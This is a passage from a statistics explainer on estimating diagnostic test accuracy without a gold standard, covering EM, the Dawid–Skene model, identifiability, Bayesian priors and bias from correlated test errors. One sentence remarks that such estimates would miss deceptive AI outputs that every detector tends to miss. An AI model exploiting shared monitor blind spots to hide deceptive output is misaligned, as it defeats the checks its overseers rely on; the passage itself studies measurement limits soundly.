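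The covariances are 0.0236 for readers 1 and 2, 0.0287 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.0232 for readers 2 and 3. The three-way moment is 0.0156, so V = 3.93. The formulas then give the same estimates that Walter and Irwig found by numerical maximization. The last column shows what happens if the majority opinion counts as the truth:

| | Latent class model | Majority as truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.4% | 4.5% |
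| Reader 1, sensitivity | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| Reader 2, sensitivity | 64.4% | 75.0% |
| Reader 3, sensitivity | 74.9% | 84.2% |
| Reader 1, specificity | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Reader 2, specificity | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Reader 3, specificity | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The majority vote gives sensitivity estimates about ten points higher than the model's. Each reader's own vote helps decide the verdict they are graded against, and the majority vote leaves out any true case that two of the three readers missed. Reader 2 does worst by either method. Walter and Irwig suggest that this reader may be less accurate or may use different criteria, but add that shared errors between readers 1 and 3 could produce the same figures.

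The closed form has a mirror solution, as the Hui–Walter model does, and taking the positive square root for each J rules it out. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) suggests choosing between the two solutions using the knowledge that most of the classifiers are better than random, or that the condition is rare.

Some data have no solution under conditional independence, because the product of the three covariances can't be negative. If two pairs of tests agree more often than expected by chance and the third pair agrees less often, the model is wrong or the sample is too small. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) proposes a stricter warning based on irrational numbers. The true prevalence in a finite sample is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational estimate proves that the errors in that sample were not exactly uncorrelated. This is correct but has little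 practical use, because chance alone produces small correlations in almost any sample. The radiologists' estimate is also irrational, but that doesn't show whether their errors were correlated enough to matter.

### The EM algorithm

With more tests or more categories there is usually no simple formula, so investigators must search for the parameter values that make the data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave an expectation–maximization (EM) method that alternates between estimating the truth about each case and estimating the error rates.

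The algorithm starts with a guess about who has the condition, commonly based on a majority vote of the tests. In the example of 10,000 people, 2,016 have at least two positive results, so the starting prevalence is 20.2%. Each test is positive in 1,688 of these people, which gives a starting sensitivity of 83.7%, and in 712 of the other 7,984, which gives a starting specificity of 91.1%.

The next step uses these figures to replace the yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. For someone positive on tests 1 and 2 and negative on test 3, Bayes' rule gives

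P(condition | + + −) = π Se₁Se₂(1 − Se₃) / [π Se₁Se₂(1 − Se₃) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)Sp₃].

The first product is 0.202 × 0.837² × 0.163 = 0.0230, and the corresponding product for people without the condition is 0.0058. The probability is therefore 79.9%, although the majority vote had treated such people as certain cases. Doing this for every pattern gives:

| Positive results | People | Majority vote | Probability after one round | True share with condition |
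|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,032 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Two | 984 | 100% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| One | 2,136 | 0% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| None | 5,848 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The algorithm then re-estimates the error rates, counting each person as a fraction of a case. Someone with a 79.9% probability of having the condition adds 0.799 to the count of people with it and 0.201 to the count of people without it. The fractions add up to 1,972 cases, a prevalence of 19.7%. Each test's positive results include 1,601 of these cases, so its estimated sensitivity is now 81.2%. The same calculation for people without the condition gives a specificity of 90.1%.

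These estimates produce new probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the figures stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". A second round moves the sensitivity to 80.7%. After that, the estimates approach the true values of 80%, 90% and 20% by less than half a point per round.

No round of EM can make the fit worse, but Jaffe and colleagues note that EM is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, which may not be the best solution, so the starting point matters. If the first guess swaps the sick and the healthy, the algorithm will usually settle on the mirror solution. If the first guess gives everyone the same probability of being sick, each test's estimated sensitivity equals its estimated false-positive rate, and every later round returns the same probabilities. To avoid poor starts, *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) used moments of the data to get initial estimates,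 and found that EM did better from these than from random starting values.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene's model allows any number of raters and categories. With K categories, the prevalence becomes a list of shares π₁ to π_K, and each rater has an error matrix instead of a sensitivity and a specificity. The entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. The probability of one case's ratings is

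Σ_k π_k Π_j θ_j(k, y_j),

where y_j is rater j's answer. For each possible truth k, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings, which assumes conditional independence, and then weights the result by how common k is. EM works as before, except that each case now has K probabilities that add up to one. If a rater skipped a case, that rater's factor drops out of the product, as Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of a guide to the statistical language Stan, explains.

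Three raters are still the minimum when there are three or four categories. With three categories, Walter and Irwig count 14 unknowns and only 8 free proportions for two raters, but 20 unknowns and 26 free proportions for three raters. With four categories, three raters give 39 unknowns and 63 free proportions.

Having many free proportions does not make up for having few cases. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Four of them rated each patient once and the fifth rated each patient three times, which gave 315 ratings for estimating 63 unknowns. Walter and Irwig warn that estimates from such sparse data are likely to be very unstable, and Dawid and Skene checked how much their estimates changed when they removed raters or patients.

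Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted a Bayesian version to the same data in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They found that most errors were off by one point on the scale, and that for 40 of the 45 patients the model gave one category a probability close to 1. Those probabilities depend on conditional independence, which may not hold here. The anaesthetists all worked from the same written form for each patient, so a misleading form could have misled several of them at once.

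Investigators can reduce the number of unknowns by restricting the error matrices. Pullin and colleagues describe a version that gives each rater a single accuracy for each true category and treats all wrong answers as equally likely. For the anaesthetists, this would leave 23 unknowns instead of 63, but it would not account for the finding that their wrong ratings were mostly off by one point.

Estimating a separate accuracy for each category can matter even when there are only two, because a single figure can hide which kind of error a rater tends to make. Pullin and colleagues also analyzed X-ray readings of 3,689 teeth by five dentists. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist saw decay. Using the model, they estimated that this dentist was much better at recognizing decayed teeth than healthy ones, while the other four rarely raised false alarms but missed more decay.

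### The Rule of Three

Walter (2021), in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, states a "Rule of Three", under which investigators can estimate a test's accuracy without a gold standard if they have at least three observations per person. The observations may all come from one test or from a mixture of tests, and the results may have any number of categories.

For one test with a yes-or-no result, the unknowns are π, Se and Sp. If the test is used three times on each person, each has zero, one, two or three positive results, which gives three free proportions, as many as there are unknowns. Using it twice would give only two. The table of 10,000 people could also describe a single test used three times on everyone, and the same formulas would give its accuracy.

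The investigators don't need to repeat the test on everyone. The formulas use only the share of people who are positive once, twice in a row and three times in a row, so only those who were positive the time before need retesting. In the example, this takes 10,000 tests, then 2,400, then 1,360, or 13,760 in total instead of 30,000. As Walter and Irwig point out, this works only if the same test is used at every stage. A different test would add two unknowns at each stage but only one new proportion.

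The calculation is right only if each person's true status does not change between tests, the test has the same error rates each time, and its errors are independent from one use to the next. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a laboratory runs each person's blood sample through the same machine three times and always gets the same result. With the error rates in the example, 2,400 people would have three positive results and 7,600 would have none. The formulas would then give a prevalence of 24% and a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, because repeating a test can reveal only errors that vary from one use to the next.

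Most real tests fall between these extremes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses a stool test for bowel cancer that detected 9 of 10 cancers on its first use. If the errors were independent, testing everyone twice would detect 99% of cancers. But the test detects blood, so if a tumor does not bleed, a second test will probably miss it too. The review describes independence as the simplest assumption and positive correlation as the more plausible one.

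Testing a new sample helps more than rereading the same one. Walter and Irwig describe a study of heart transplant patients in which one pathologist graded up to three biopsies per patient for signs of rejection. A biopsy can miss rejection because the needle took healthy tissue, and another biopsy gives a new chance of finding it. But if the pathologist consistently misjudges a certain kind of tissue, further biopsies will repeat the error.

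The Dawid–Skene model can also use repeated ratings by one rater, and *BayesPath* (2026) applies it to an AI system that labels pathology slides by tissue type, once for each of several views of a slide. Without using the true labels, its version of EM recovered the system's main errors, including a tendency to mistake heart for muscle. Repeated labels alone could not have exposed an error that the system made on every view, but *BayesPath* also gives each slide its own starting probabilities, which provide further evidence. It uses each label's share of the votes instead of its number of votes, so all the views of a slide together count as one vote. This limits the damage if the views share an error, but it also means the method no longer relies on the Rule of Three.

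## When the data cannot settle the answer, and what prior information adds

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters uniquely. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) treats identifiability as a question that comes before statistical inference, because it takes the exact probability of every pattern of results as known. If two sets of parameter values predict the same probabilities, no sample can distinguish them.

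### One table, many answers

In 1982 and 1983, researchers in Montreal tested newly arrived Cambodian refugees for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, analyzed the results for 162 people:

| | Stool positive | Stool negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serology positive | 38 | 87 | 125 |
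| Serology negative | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 122 | 162 |

The stool examination is positive only if someone sees the worm under a microscope, so it rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Serology detects antibodies, which can persist after a cure or react to other parasites. The estimated prevalence is 24.7% from the stool examination and 77.2% from serology.

A latent class model does not resolve the disagreement. Suppose that the tests are conditionally independent and that the stool examination never gives a false positive. Each column below then reproduces the four counts exactly:

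| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 24.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| Stool examination, Se | 100% | 49.4% | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| Stool examination, Sp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Serology, Se | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Serology, Sp | 28.7% | 40.7% | 76.4% | 100% |

In the first solution, 40 people are infected and serology wrongly flags 87 others. In the last, about 132 people are infected and the stool examination misses 92 of them. If J is above zero for both tests, the model can fit the counts exactly at any prevalence between 20.4% and 81.2%, but not outside that range.

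### Why counting is not enough

A model needs at least as many free proportions as unknowns. By Hui and Walter's count for R tests in S populations, that means

S(2^R − 1) ≥ 2R + S.

Two tests in one population fall short, while two tests in two populations and three tests in one population just meet the requirement.

Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, write that people commonly assume a model is identifiable if it has at least as many free proportions as unknowns, although Leo Goodman showed in 1974 that this is wrong. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of two coronavirus tests in three groups of people, calls its model fully identifiable because there are nine free proportions and seven unknowns. The count would be the same if all three groups had the same prevalence, but infinitely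 many answers would then fit the data.

That failure happens only at special parameter values, but Goodman's example fails at almost every value. It has four yes-or-no tests and three latent classes, which might be no disease, mild disease and severe disease. The model has 14 unknowns, and the data have 15 free proportions, but under the model these proportions must satisfy two equations that leave only 13 of them free. The equations come from arranging the proportions of the 16 possible result patterns in a 4 × 4 table, with the results of tests 1 and 2 down the side and those of tests 3 and 4 along the top. Each class contributes a table whose rows are proportional to one another, and a sum of three such tables always has a determinant of zero. Pairing the tests in the two other possible ways gives two more determinants that must be zero, but the third follows from the first two.

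Specialists can get the conditions for identifiability wrong. Statisticians often settle for local identifiability, meaning that no other parameter values close to the true ones fit equally well. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) showed that conditions published in 2004 for latent class models that include personal characteristics such as age were necessary for local identifiability but did not guarantee it.

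### What three informative tests guarantee

The three-test model with two classes is on firmer ground, because a theorem by Joseph Kruskal covers it. For each test, write a matrix with one row per class, containing the probability of each result in that class. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. As Allman and colleagues state the theorem for r classes, three conditionally independent tests determine all the parameters, apart from the naming of the classes, if every class has some members and

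I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For a yes-or-no test and two classes, the matrix has rows (Se, 1 − Se) and (1 − Sp, Sp). Its determinant is Se + Sp − 1, which is J, so its rank is 2 if the test is informative and 1 if it is useless. Three informative tests give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the required total. If one of the three is useless, the total is 5 and a unique solution is no longer guaranteed. There is in fact no unique solution then, because a useless test adds no information to the other two.

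The theorem does not rule out the mirror solution, in which the classes are swapped. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs, excludes this solution by restricting the sensitivity and specificity of its less specific tests to values above 50%.

With more than three tests, investigators can combine them into three groups and apply the theorem to the groups. Allman and colleagues used this approach to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no tests are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three classes therefore need at most five tests, one more than in Goodman's example. This guarantee is generic, meaning that it can fail only at exceptional parameter values, which form a set of zero volume. Allman and colleagues consider generic identifiability sufficient for data analysis,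 though a study whose true parameter values lie close to an exceptional point may still need a very large sample.

### Priors and the Gibbs sampler

With only two tests and one population, investigators need information beyond the test results. They could fix two of the five unknowns at assumed values and solve for the rest. Joseph and colleagues object that nobody knows those values exactly, and that the resulting intervals don't account for that uncertainty. Their Bayesian method replaces the fixed values with prior distributions, which describe how plausible each possible value is before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then combines the priors with the data to give a posterior distribution.

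They used Beta distributions, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. A Beta(a, b) prior carries about as much information as a previous sample of a + b people, a of whom tested positive. A panel of experts in tropical disease judged that the stool examination's sensitivity lay between 5% and 45%. Joseph and colleagues set the mean m at the middle of that range, 0.25, and the standard deviation s at a quarter of its width, 0.10. Then

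a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 = 17.75,

which gives a = 4.44 and b = 13.31. The experts' opinion therefore counts for as much as testing about 18 people known to be infected. For the prevalence, about which they knew very little, they used a uniform prior. *Transrenal DNA-based diagnosis of Strongyloides stercoralis (Grassi, 1879) infection* later used the same recipe to set priors for three tests for this parasite.

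The posterior has no convenient formula, so Joseph and colleagues drew random values from it with a Gibbs sampler. This procedure resembles the EM algorithm, but it draws values at random where EM calculates a single best estimate. Each cycle has two steps:

1. Given the current parameter values, draw the number of infected people in each cell of the table.
2. Given those numbers, draw new values for the prevalence and for each test's sensitivity and specificity.

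Suppose the current prevalence is 50%, the stool examination has Se = 0.25 and Sp = 0.95, and serology has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.70. Someone positive only on serology is infected with probability

(0.5 × 0.75 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.30) = 67.8%.

The sampler draws the number of infected people in that cell from a binomial distribution with 87 trials and this probability, and might get 59. If it also draws 35 infected people among those positive on both tests, 1 among those positive only on stool and 6 among those negative on both, then 101 people are infected and 61 are not. It then draws the new prevalence from a Beta(1 + 101, 1 + 61) distribution. The stool examination was positive in 36 of the 101 infected people, so the sampler draws its new sensitivity from Beta(4.44 + 36, 13.31 + 65), which has a mean of 34%.

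Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles and discarded the first 500. They also repeated the analysis from several starting points, because a sampler can appear to have settled before it has explored all the plausible values. Medians and 95% intervals were:

| | Prior | Posterior, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% (3–98%) | 76% (52–91%) |
| Stool examination, Se | 24% (7–47%) | 31% (22–44%) |
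| Stool examination, Sp | 95% (89–99%) | 96% (91–99%) |
| Serology, Se | 81% (63–92%) | 89% (80–95%) |
| Serology, Sp | 72% (31–96%) | 67% (36–95%) |

The lower end of the prevalence interval comes mainly from the experts. If the stool examination almost never gives a false positive, the prevalence is about equal to the proportion who tested positive (24.7%) divided by the examination's sensitivity. The experts thought that the sensitivity was at most 45%, which puts the prevalence at about 55% or more. The upper end depends more on the counts. The model can fit them exactly only if the prevalence is at most 81%, but the small sample extends the interval to 91%. Adding serology mainly narrowed the interval, since the stool results and the priors alone had already given a median of 74%, with an interval of 41–98%.

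### When a larger sample does not help

Solutions 2 and 3 in the earlier table fit the counts equally well. They differ in prevalence, the sensitivity of the stool examination and the specificity of serology. The prior for prevalence is uniform, so it favors neither solution, but the priors for the other two make solution 3 about 28 times as plausible as solution 2. Because both solutions predict the same results, the data could not change that ratio, however many refugees were tested.

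Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, describes the general case by dividing the parameters into two parts. The first part determines the distribution of the data, and here it consists of the three free proportions in the table. The second part, which could be the prevalence and one test's sensitivity, has no effect on the data once the first part is fixed. As the sample grows, the posterior for the first part narrows to a point, while the posterior for the second part approaches its prior distribution conditional on that point and narrows no further.

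The data can still be informative about the second part, because the proportions limit which values are possible. Gustafson calls this indirect learning. In the refugee data, it excludes a prevalence of 10% or 95% once sampling error is negligible. Within the remaining range, only the prior distinguishes one value from another.

Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies*, calculated how precisely a larger study could estimate the prevalence of *Strongyloides* infection. They used the 1995 results as priors, so the 95% interval for prevalence was about 39 percentage points wide before any new data. With an infinite sample, its average width would fall to 25.9 points with serology alone and 19.8 points with both tests. Reaching an average width of 20 points would take 32,809 people using both tests, and no sample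 size would be enough to reach 10 points.

A third test removes this limit if it is informative and conditionally independent of the other two. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, considered adding a third test with sensitivity and specificity both between 60% and 80%. An average interval width of 10 percentage points would then require 5,660 people, still far more than the 384 or fewer that a standard calculation gives for a perfect test.

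Knowing one test's accuracy well may not be enough to measure another's. In 2004, Dendukuri and colleagues considered a study that would compare a new chlamydia test with culture. Culture's sensitivity had been estimated from earlier data at 70% and its specificity at 99.5%, with standard errors of only 3 and 0.2 percentage points. They wanted an interval 10 points wide that would contain the true value with 95% probability on average. Estimating the new test's sensitivity this precisely required 2,261 people, but no sample was large enough for its specificity. Because culture misses about 30% of infections, a positive result on the new test alone may be an infection that culture missed rather than a false positive.

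### The case for using such models, and the case against

*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the usual advice for two tests in one population, which is to use informative priors on at least two parameters, because there are two more unknowns than free proportions. Such priors make an answer possible, but they do not make the model identifiable. Only fixing two parameters exactly would do that, and it can hide a lot of uncertainty. Joseph and colleagues fixed serology's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70%, used the serology results alone, and got an interval of 78–99% for prevalence. When they used the experts' ranges instead of fixed values, the interval was 23–99%. The wider interval is a better reflection of the uncertainty, because nobody could defend treating the sensitivity and specificity as known exactly.

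Gustafson gives another argument for tolerating a model that is not identifiable. He simulated studies of 2,000 people with two conditionally independent tests. One analysis treated them as a single population and gave all four sensitivities and specificities the same crude prior, with a mean of 82%. Another divided them into two populations whose prevalences differed by 7 points, which makes the model identifiable, and used flat priors. The table shows the typical error in the estimated prevalence (its root mean square) and how often an 80% interval contained the true value:

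| True values | Analysis | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 30%; Se 80%, 80%; Sp 75%, 90% | One population, crude prior | 1.9 points | 100% |
| | Two populations, flat priors | 6.4 points | 93% |
| Prevalence 15%; Se 95%, 90%; Sp 65%, 85% | One population, crude prior | 7.6 points | 4% |
| | Two populations, flat priors | 13.3 points | 23% |

The non-identifiable analysis had the smaller error in both settings. When Gustafson also gave the two-population analysis the crude prior, its errors fell to 2.1 and 7.2 points, so the prior mattered more than identifiability. This result applies to populations with similar prevalences. The two-population model depends much less on prior information when the prevalences differ widely.

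The second setting is also the best evidence against relying on such models. One test's true specificity was 65%, about two standard deviations below the mean of the crude prior. The analysis therefore counted many false positives as real cases, and its 80% intervals contained the true prevalence in only 4% of the simulated studies. A larger sample would not have corrected this error. With a slightly different prior, whose mean was 91%, the intervals contained the true prevalence in 91% of the studies. Both priors represent much the same opinion, that the tests are good but not perfect, and an investigator could easily have chosen either.

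If the true values were drawn from the investigator's prior, the credible intervals would have the right coverage on average, whether or not the model was identifiable. The priors therefore need to be accurate, which is hard to check. Experts base their opinions partly on published studies, which may have compared tests with imperfect references. Errors in those studies can pass into the prior and then into the new estimate.

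Joseph and colleagues recommend reporting results for several priors when opinions differ. When they made the range for every test parameter 10 points wider, the interval for the prevalence of *Strongyloides* changed from 52–91% to 41–91%, and with ranges 10 points narrower it was 58–94%. Reporting the range that the counts allow without any priors, here 20–81%, would also help readers see how much the experts contributed. The analysis is then useful for working out what beliefs about two familiar tests imply about prevalence. It is much less useful for a new test in a field where nobody reliably knows any test's accuracy, because there is little basis for choosing one prior over another.

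### Identifiable models with too little information

An identifiable model can also give very wide intervals. In the example used for the closed-form solution, three tests each have Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90, and the prevalence is 20%. The solution depends on the three-way moment t, which is 0.0329. In a sample of 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.0036, or a ninth of t. If all three tests instead have Se = Sp = 0.60, J falls from 0.70 to 0.20. Kruskal's condition still holds, but t is proportional to the product of the three J's and drops to 0.0008, while its standard error is 0.0039, about five times t. Estimating t with the same relative precision as in the first case would take more than two million people.

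Rare conditions cause a different shortage, because the sample contains few cases. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten. Even if investigators knew who had the condition, their estimate of a test's sensitivity would have a standard error of 13 percentage points if the true value were 80%. They could estimate the specificity to within about one point from the 990 people without the condition.

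Published sample sizes do not always distinguish these shortages from a failure of identifiability. In 2010, Dendukuri and colleagues also planned a study of a new genetic method for telling whether tuberculosis cases belong to the same chain of transmission. With three tests the model was identifiable, but their most lenient criterion required 17,300 cases, and under the strictest they reported an infinite sample size. Their software reports infinity whenever 100,000 is not enough, so this result may mean only that the study would be impossibly large. For two *Strongyloides* tests, by contrast, the 2004 calculation shows that no sample could give an interval 10 points wide.

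The two problems can also occur together. In the refugee study, the posterior interval for serology's specificity, 36–95%, is almost the same as the prior interval, 31–96%. Joseph and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of uninfected people, about 39 by their estimate. But the model would not have determined the specificity even with thousands of uninfected people.

Simulation can help separate the two causes. Investigators can generate artificial data from plausible parameter values, fit the model, and repeat this with a hundred times as many people. If the model is identifiable, the intervals should eventually shrink to about a tenth of their width. If the model is not identifiable, at least some of the intervals will level off, and the investigators need another test, a second population or better prior knowledge instead of a larger sample.

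## How dependence between tests biases the estimates

An identifiable model fitted to a large sample gives one precise answer, but it will be wrong if the tests make the same mistakes. The model assumes that all agreement beyond chance is due to the disease, so shared errors make the tests look more accurate than they are. Walter and Irwig expect dependence to be mostly positive in practice.

### A worked example

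In the population used for the closed-form solution, 2,000 of 10,000 people have the condition and three tests each have Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90. If tests 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.08 among people with the condition, while test 3's errors remain unrelated to theirs, then 72% of cases test positive on both tests 1 and 2 instead of 64%, and 12% test negative on both instead of 4%. This would happen if a fifth of the cases were hard for both tests to detect, so that each test caught only 23% of them but 94% of the rest.

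| Results on tests 1, 2 and 3 | Unrelated errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1,032 | 1,160 |
| + + − | 328 | 360 |
| + − + or − + + | 656 | 400 |
| + − − or − + − | 1,424 | 1,360 |
| − − + | 712 | 840 |
| − − − | 5,848 | 5,880 |

Each test is still positive in 24% of people. The share positive on both test 1 and test 2 rises from 13.6% to 15.2%, which raises their covariance from 0.0784 to 0.0944. The other two covariances stay at 0.0784. The three-way moment is

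t = 0.116 − 0.24 × (0.152 + 0.136 + 0.136) + 2 × 0.24³ = 0.0419,

so V = 0.0419/√(0.0944 × 0.0784²) = 1.74 and π = ½(1 − 1.74/2.65) = 0.172. With π(1 − π) = 0.1424, the informativeness of tests 1 and 2 is √(0.0944/0.1424) = 0.814, and that of test 3 is 0.0784/√(0.0944 × 0.1424) = 0.676.

The model thus estimates the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 at 91.4% instead of 80%, but gets their specificity right. For test 3, it gets the sensitivity right but puts the specificity at 87.6% instead of 90%. It also puts the prevalence at 17.2% instead of 20%. These wrong values reproduce every total in the last column exactly, so no goodness-of-fit test could detect the problem.

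### Where the missing cases go

The model estimates 1,719 cases, 281 fewer than the true 2,000. All its estimates are exactly what we would get by moving 281 cases into the healthy group. Tests 1 and 2 both miss most of these 281 people, and as a group their results on those two tests look just like those of healthy people. The remaining 1,719 cases are easier to detect, and tests 1 and 2 each catch 91.4% of them. Test 3 catches 80% of the 281, the same share as for other cases, but these 225 correct detections now count as false alarms.

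The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let c be the covariance of tests 1 and 2 among people with the condition, and μ the share of cases that moves to the healthy group. Removing people on whom the tests do no better than on healthy people raises each test's J to J/(1 − μ). The cases are now a mixture of two groups in which errors are unrelated, so the covariance formula from the Hui–Walter model applies to them:

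c = μ(1 − μ) × J₁/(1 − μ) × J₂/(1 − μ) = J₁J₂ μ/(1 − μ).

Solving for μ gives c/(J₁J₂ + c), which is 0.08/0.57, or 14%, in the example. The estimates then follow:

estimated Se₁ = Se₁ + c/J₂

estimated π = π J₁J₂/(J₁J₂ + c).

In the example, the first formula gives 0.80 + 0.08/0.70 = 0.914. The formula divides the covariance by the other test's J, so the bias is largest when the other test is weak. The same covariance between two tests with J = 0.25 would add 32 percentage points to each sensitivity instead of 11. If the formula gives a sensitivity above 100%, software that restricts estimates to possible values will report 100%.

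Prevalence does not appear in the formula for sensitivity. According to Walter and Irwig, Pamela Vacek's 1985 analysis of the Hui–Walter model showed that positive dependence generally makes error rates look too low, and that the true prevalence does not affect the size of this bias either. This is because the model counts the same share of cases as healthy in every population, provided the covariance is the same in each. Adding populations would not expose the error, because the model would still fit perfectly.

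### The direction of the bias

Shared false alarms have the opposite effect on prevalence. If tests 1 and 2 tend to flag the same healthy people, the model counts some of those people as cases. The specificity of both tests then looks too high, and test 3 appears to miss cases when it correctly clears these people. The table applies the three-test formulas to the running example:

| Dependence between tests 1 and 2 | Prevalence | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 |
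|---|---|---|---|
| None (true values) | 20.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 90.0% |
| Positive among the diseased (0.08) | 17.2% | Se 91.4%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 87.6% |
| Positive among the healthy (0.045) | 26.7% | Se 80.0%, Sp 96.4% | Se 62.4%, Sp 90.0% |
| Positive in both groups (0.08 and 0.045) | 22.7% | Se 90.6%, Sp 95.6% | Se 64.0%, Sp 87.8% |
| Negative among the diseased (−0.04) | 21.8% | Se 74.3%, Sp 90.0% | Se 80.0%, Sp 91.6% |
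| Negative among the healthy (−0.01) | 18.3% | Se 80.0%, Sp 88.6% | Se 86.4%, Sp 90.0% |

The positive covariances are half their largest possible values, and the negative ones are as negative as possible. Negative dependence, where the tests tend to err on different people, makes accurate tests look worse. It can bias the estimates less here because tests that rarely err already have few errors in common.

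When dependence is positive in both groups, the prevalence estimate can be too high or too low, depending on whether the model counts more non-cases as cases than it misses true cases. Test 3 has the lowest estimated accuracy in that row, although all three tests are equally accurate. An investigator who relied on these estimates to choose a test would reject Test 3, the only one whose errors are unrelated to the others'.

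If test 3 also caught only 23% of the hard fifth of cases and 94% of the rest, no test would be left to reveal the hard cases. The model would estimate a sensitivity of 93.7% for all three tests and a prevalence of 16.3%, close to the values for a population without the hard cases. The estimates would similarly leave out deceptive outputs that every AI detector tends to miss.

### How large the bias can be

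Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied many combinations of prevalence, error rates and dependence. The estimated error rates were usually too low for dependent tests and too high for an independent test. The estimated prevalence was usually too high when the true value was below 50%.

The size of the bias varied greatly. In one setting, the prevalence was 40%, every test had false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%, and two of the three tests had the strongest dependence that the method allowed. The estimated prevalence was 40.1%, and every estimated error rate was within three percentage points of the truth. In another setting, the prevalence was 5% and the false-positive rate was 25%. The estimated prevalence was then 17.6%. Each test missed 10% of cases, but the estimated miss rates were 0% for the two dependent tests and 47% for the independent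 one.

Torrance warns that the method is most dangerous in screening, where the condition is rare and the tests often give false positives. Such tests can wrongly flag many of the same healthy people, who can outnumber the real cases even if they are only a small fraction of the healthy group.

Some of the bias in Torrance's results comes from how the calculations introduce dependence. When two tests share an error, the supposedly independent third test is also wrong more often than usual. For example, with 5% prevalence and 10% error rates, the third test is positive in 29% of the false alarms that the other two share, instead of 10%. The model estimates that the dependent tests miss no cases. With the same covariances and a truly independent third test, it would estimate that they miss 8.9%, close to the true 10%. The warning about screening still holds after this correction. In the setting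 where the model estimated a 5% prevalence as 17.6%, the estimate with a truly independent third test would be 21%.

Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, concluded that the bias is often relatively small but may be more serious when prevalence and specificity are low. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) considered dependence caused by a characteristic that affects both tests, and found that the bias was generally small even when the characteristic's effect was moderate.

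Suppose that half the cases are severe and half are mild, and that two tests each detect 90% of the severe cases and 70% of the mild ones. The covariance between the tests among cases is then 0.01. By the formula for sensitivity, this adds only 1.4 points to each estimated sensitivity if J = 0.70. A bias of 11 points requires a group of cases that both tests usually miss.

### When a model must overstate accuracy

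In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, Spencer (2008) gives a more general argument, extending a result John Uebersax published in 1988. Spencer distinguishes the model's latent classes from people's true status. He assumes that each test is positive at least as often in the model's "diseased" class as in its "healthy" class, and that among people in the same latent class, the test results are independent of true status.

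People who are truly healthy may then belong to either class. A test's actual false-positive rate is therefore a weighted average of its positive rates in the two classes, but the model's estimate is the lower of those two rates. The same reasoning applies to missed cases, so the model can estimate the error rates correctly or underestimate them, but it cannot overestimate them.

Only the second condition can fail. In the worked example it holds for tests 1 and 2, because the 281 misplaced cases have results like those of healthy people on both. It fails for test 3, which is positive in 80% of those cases but in only 10% of the other people in the "healthy" class. Spencer's result is therefore compatible with Torrance's finding that an independent test can look worse than it is.

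Spencer also describes a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau in which the truth was on file. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three differently worded questions, whether they had ever received a bad grade, and compared the answers with the registrar's records of who had received a D or an F:

| | True share of bad grades missed | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F'?" | 26.2% | 2.1% |
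| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| "What was the worst grade you ever received?" | 25.0% | 1.2% |

Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or did not want to admit it, would probably have given the same false answer each time. The published rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had received such a grade, but the model's estimate comes to about 45%. The model estimated the false positive rates well, each to within one percentage point of the true rates of 2–3%.

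### The hearing tests

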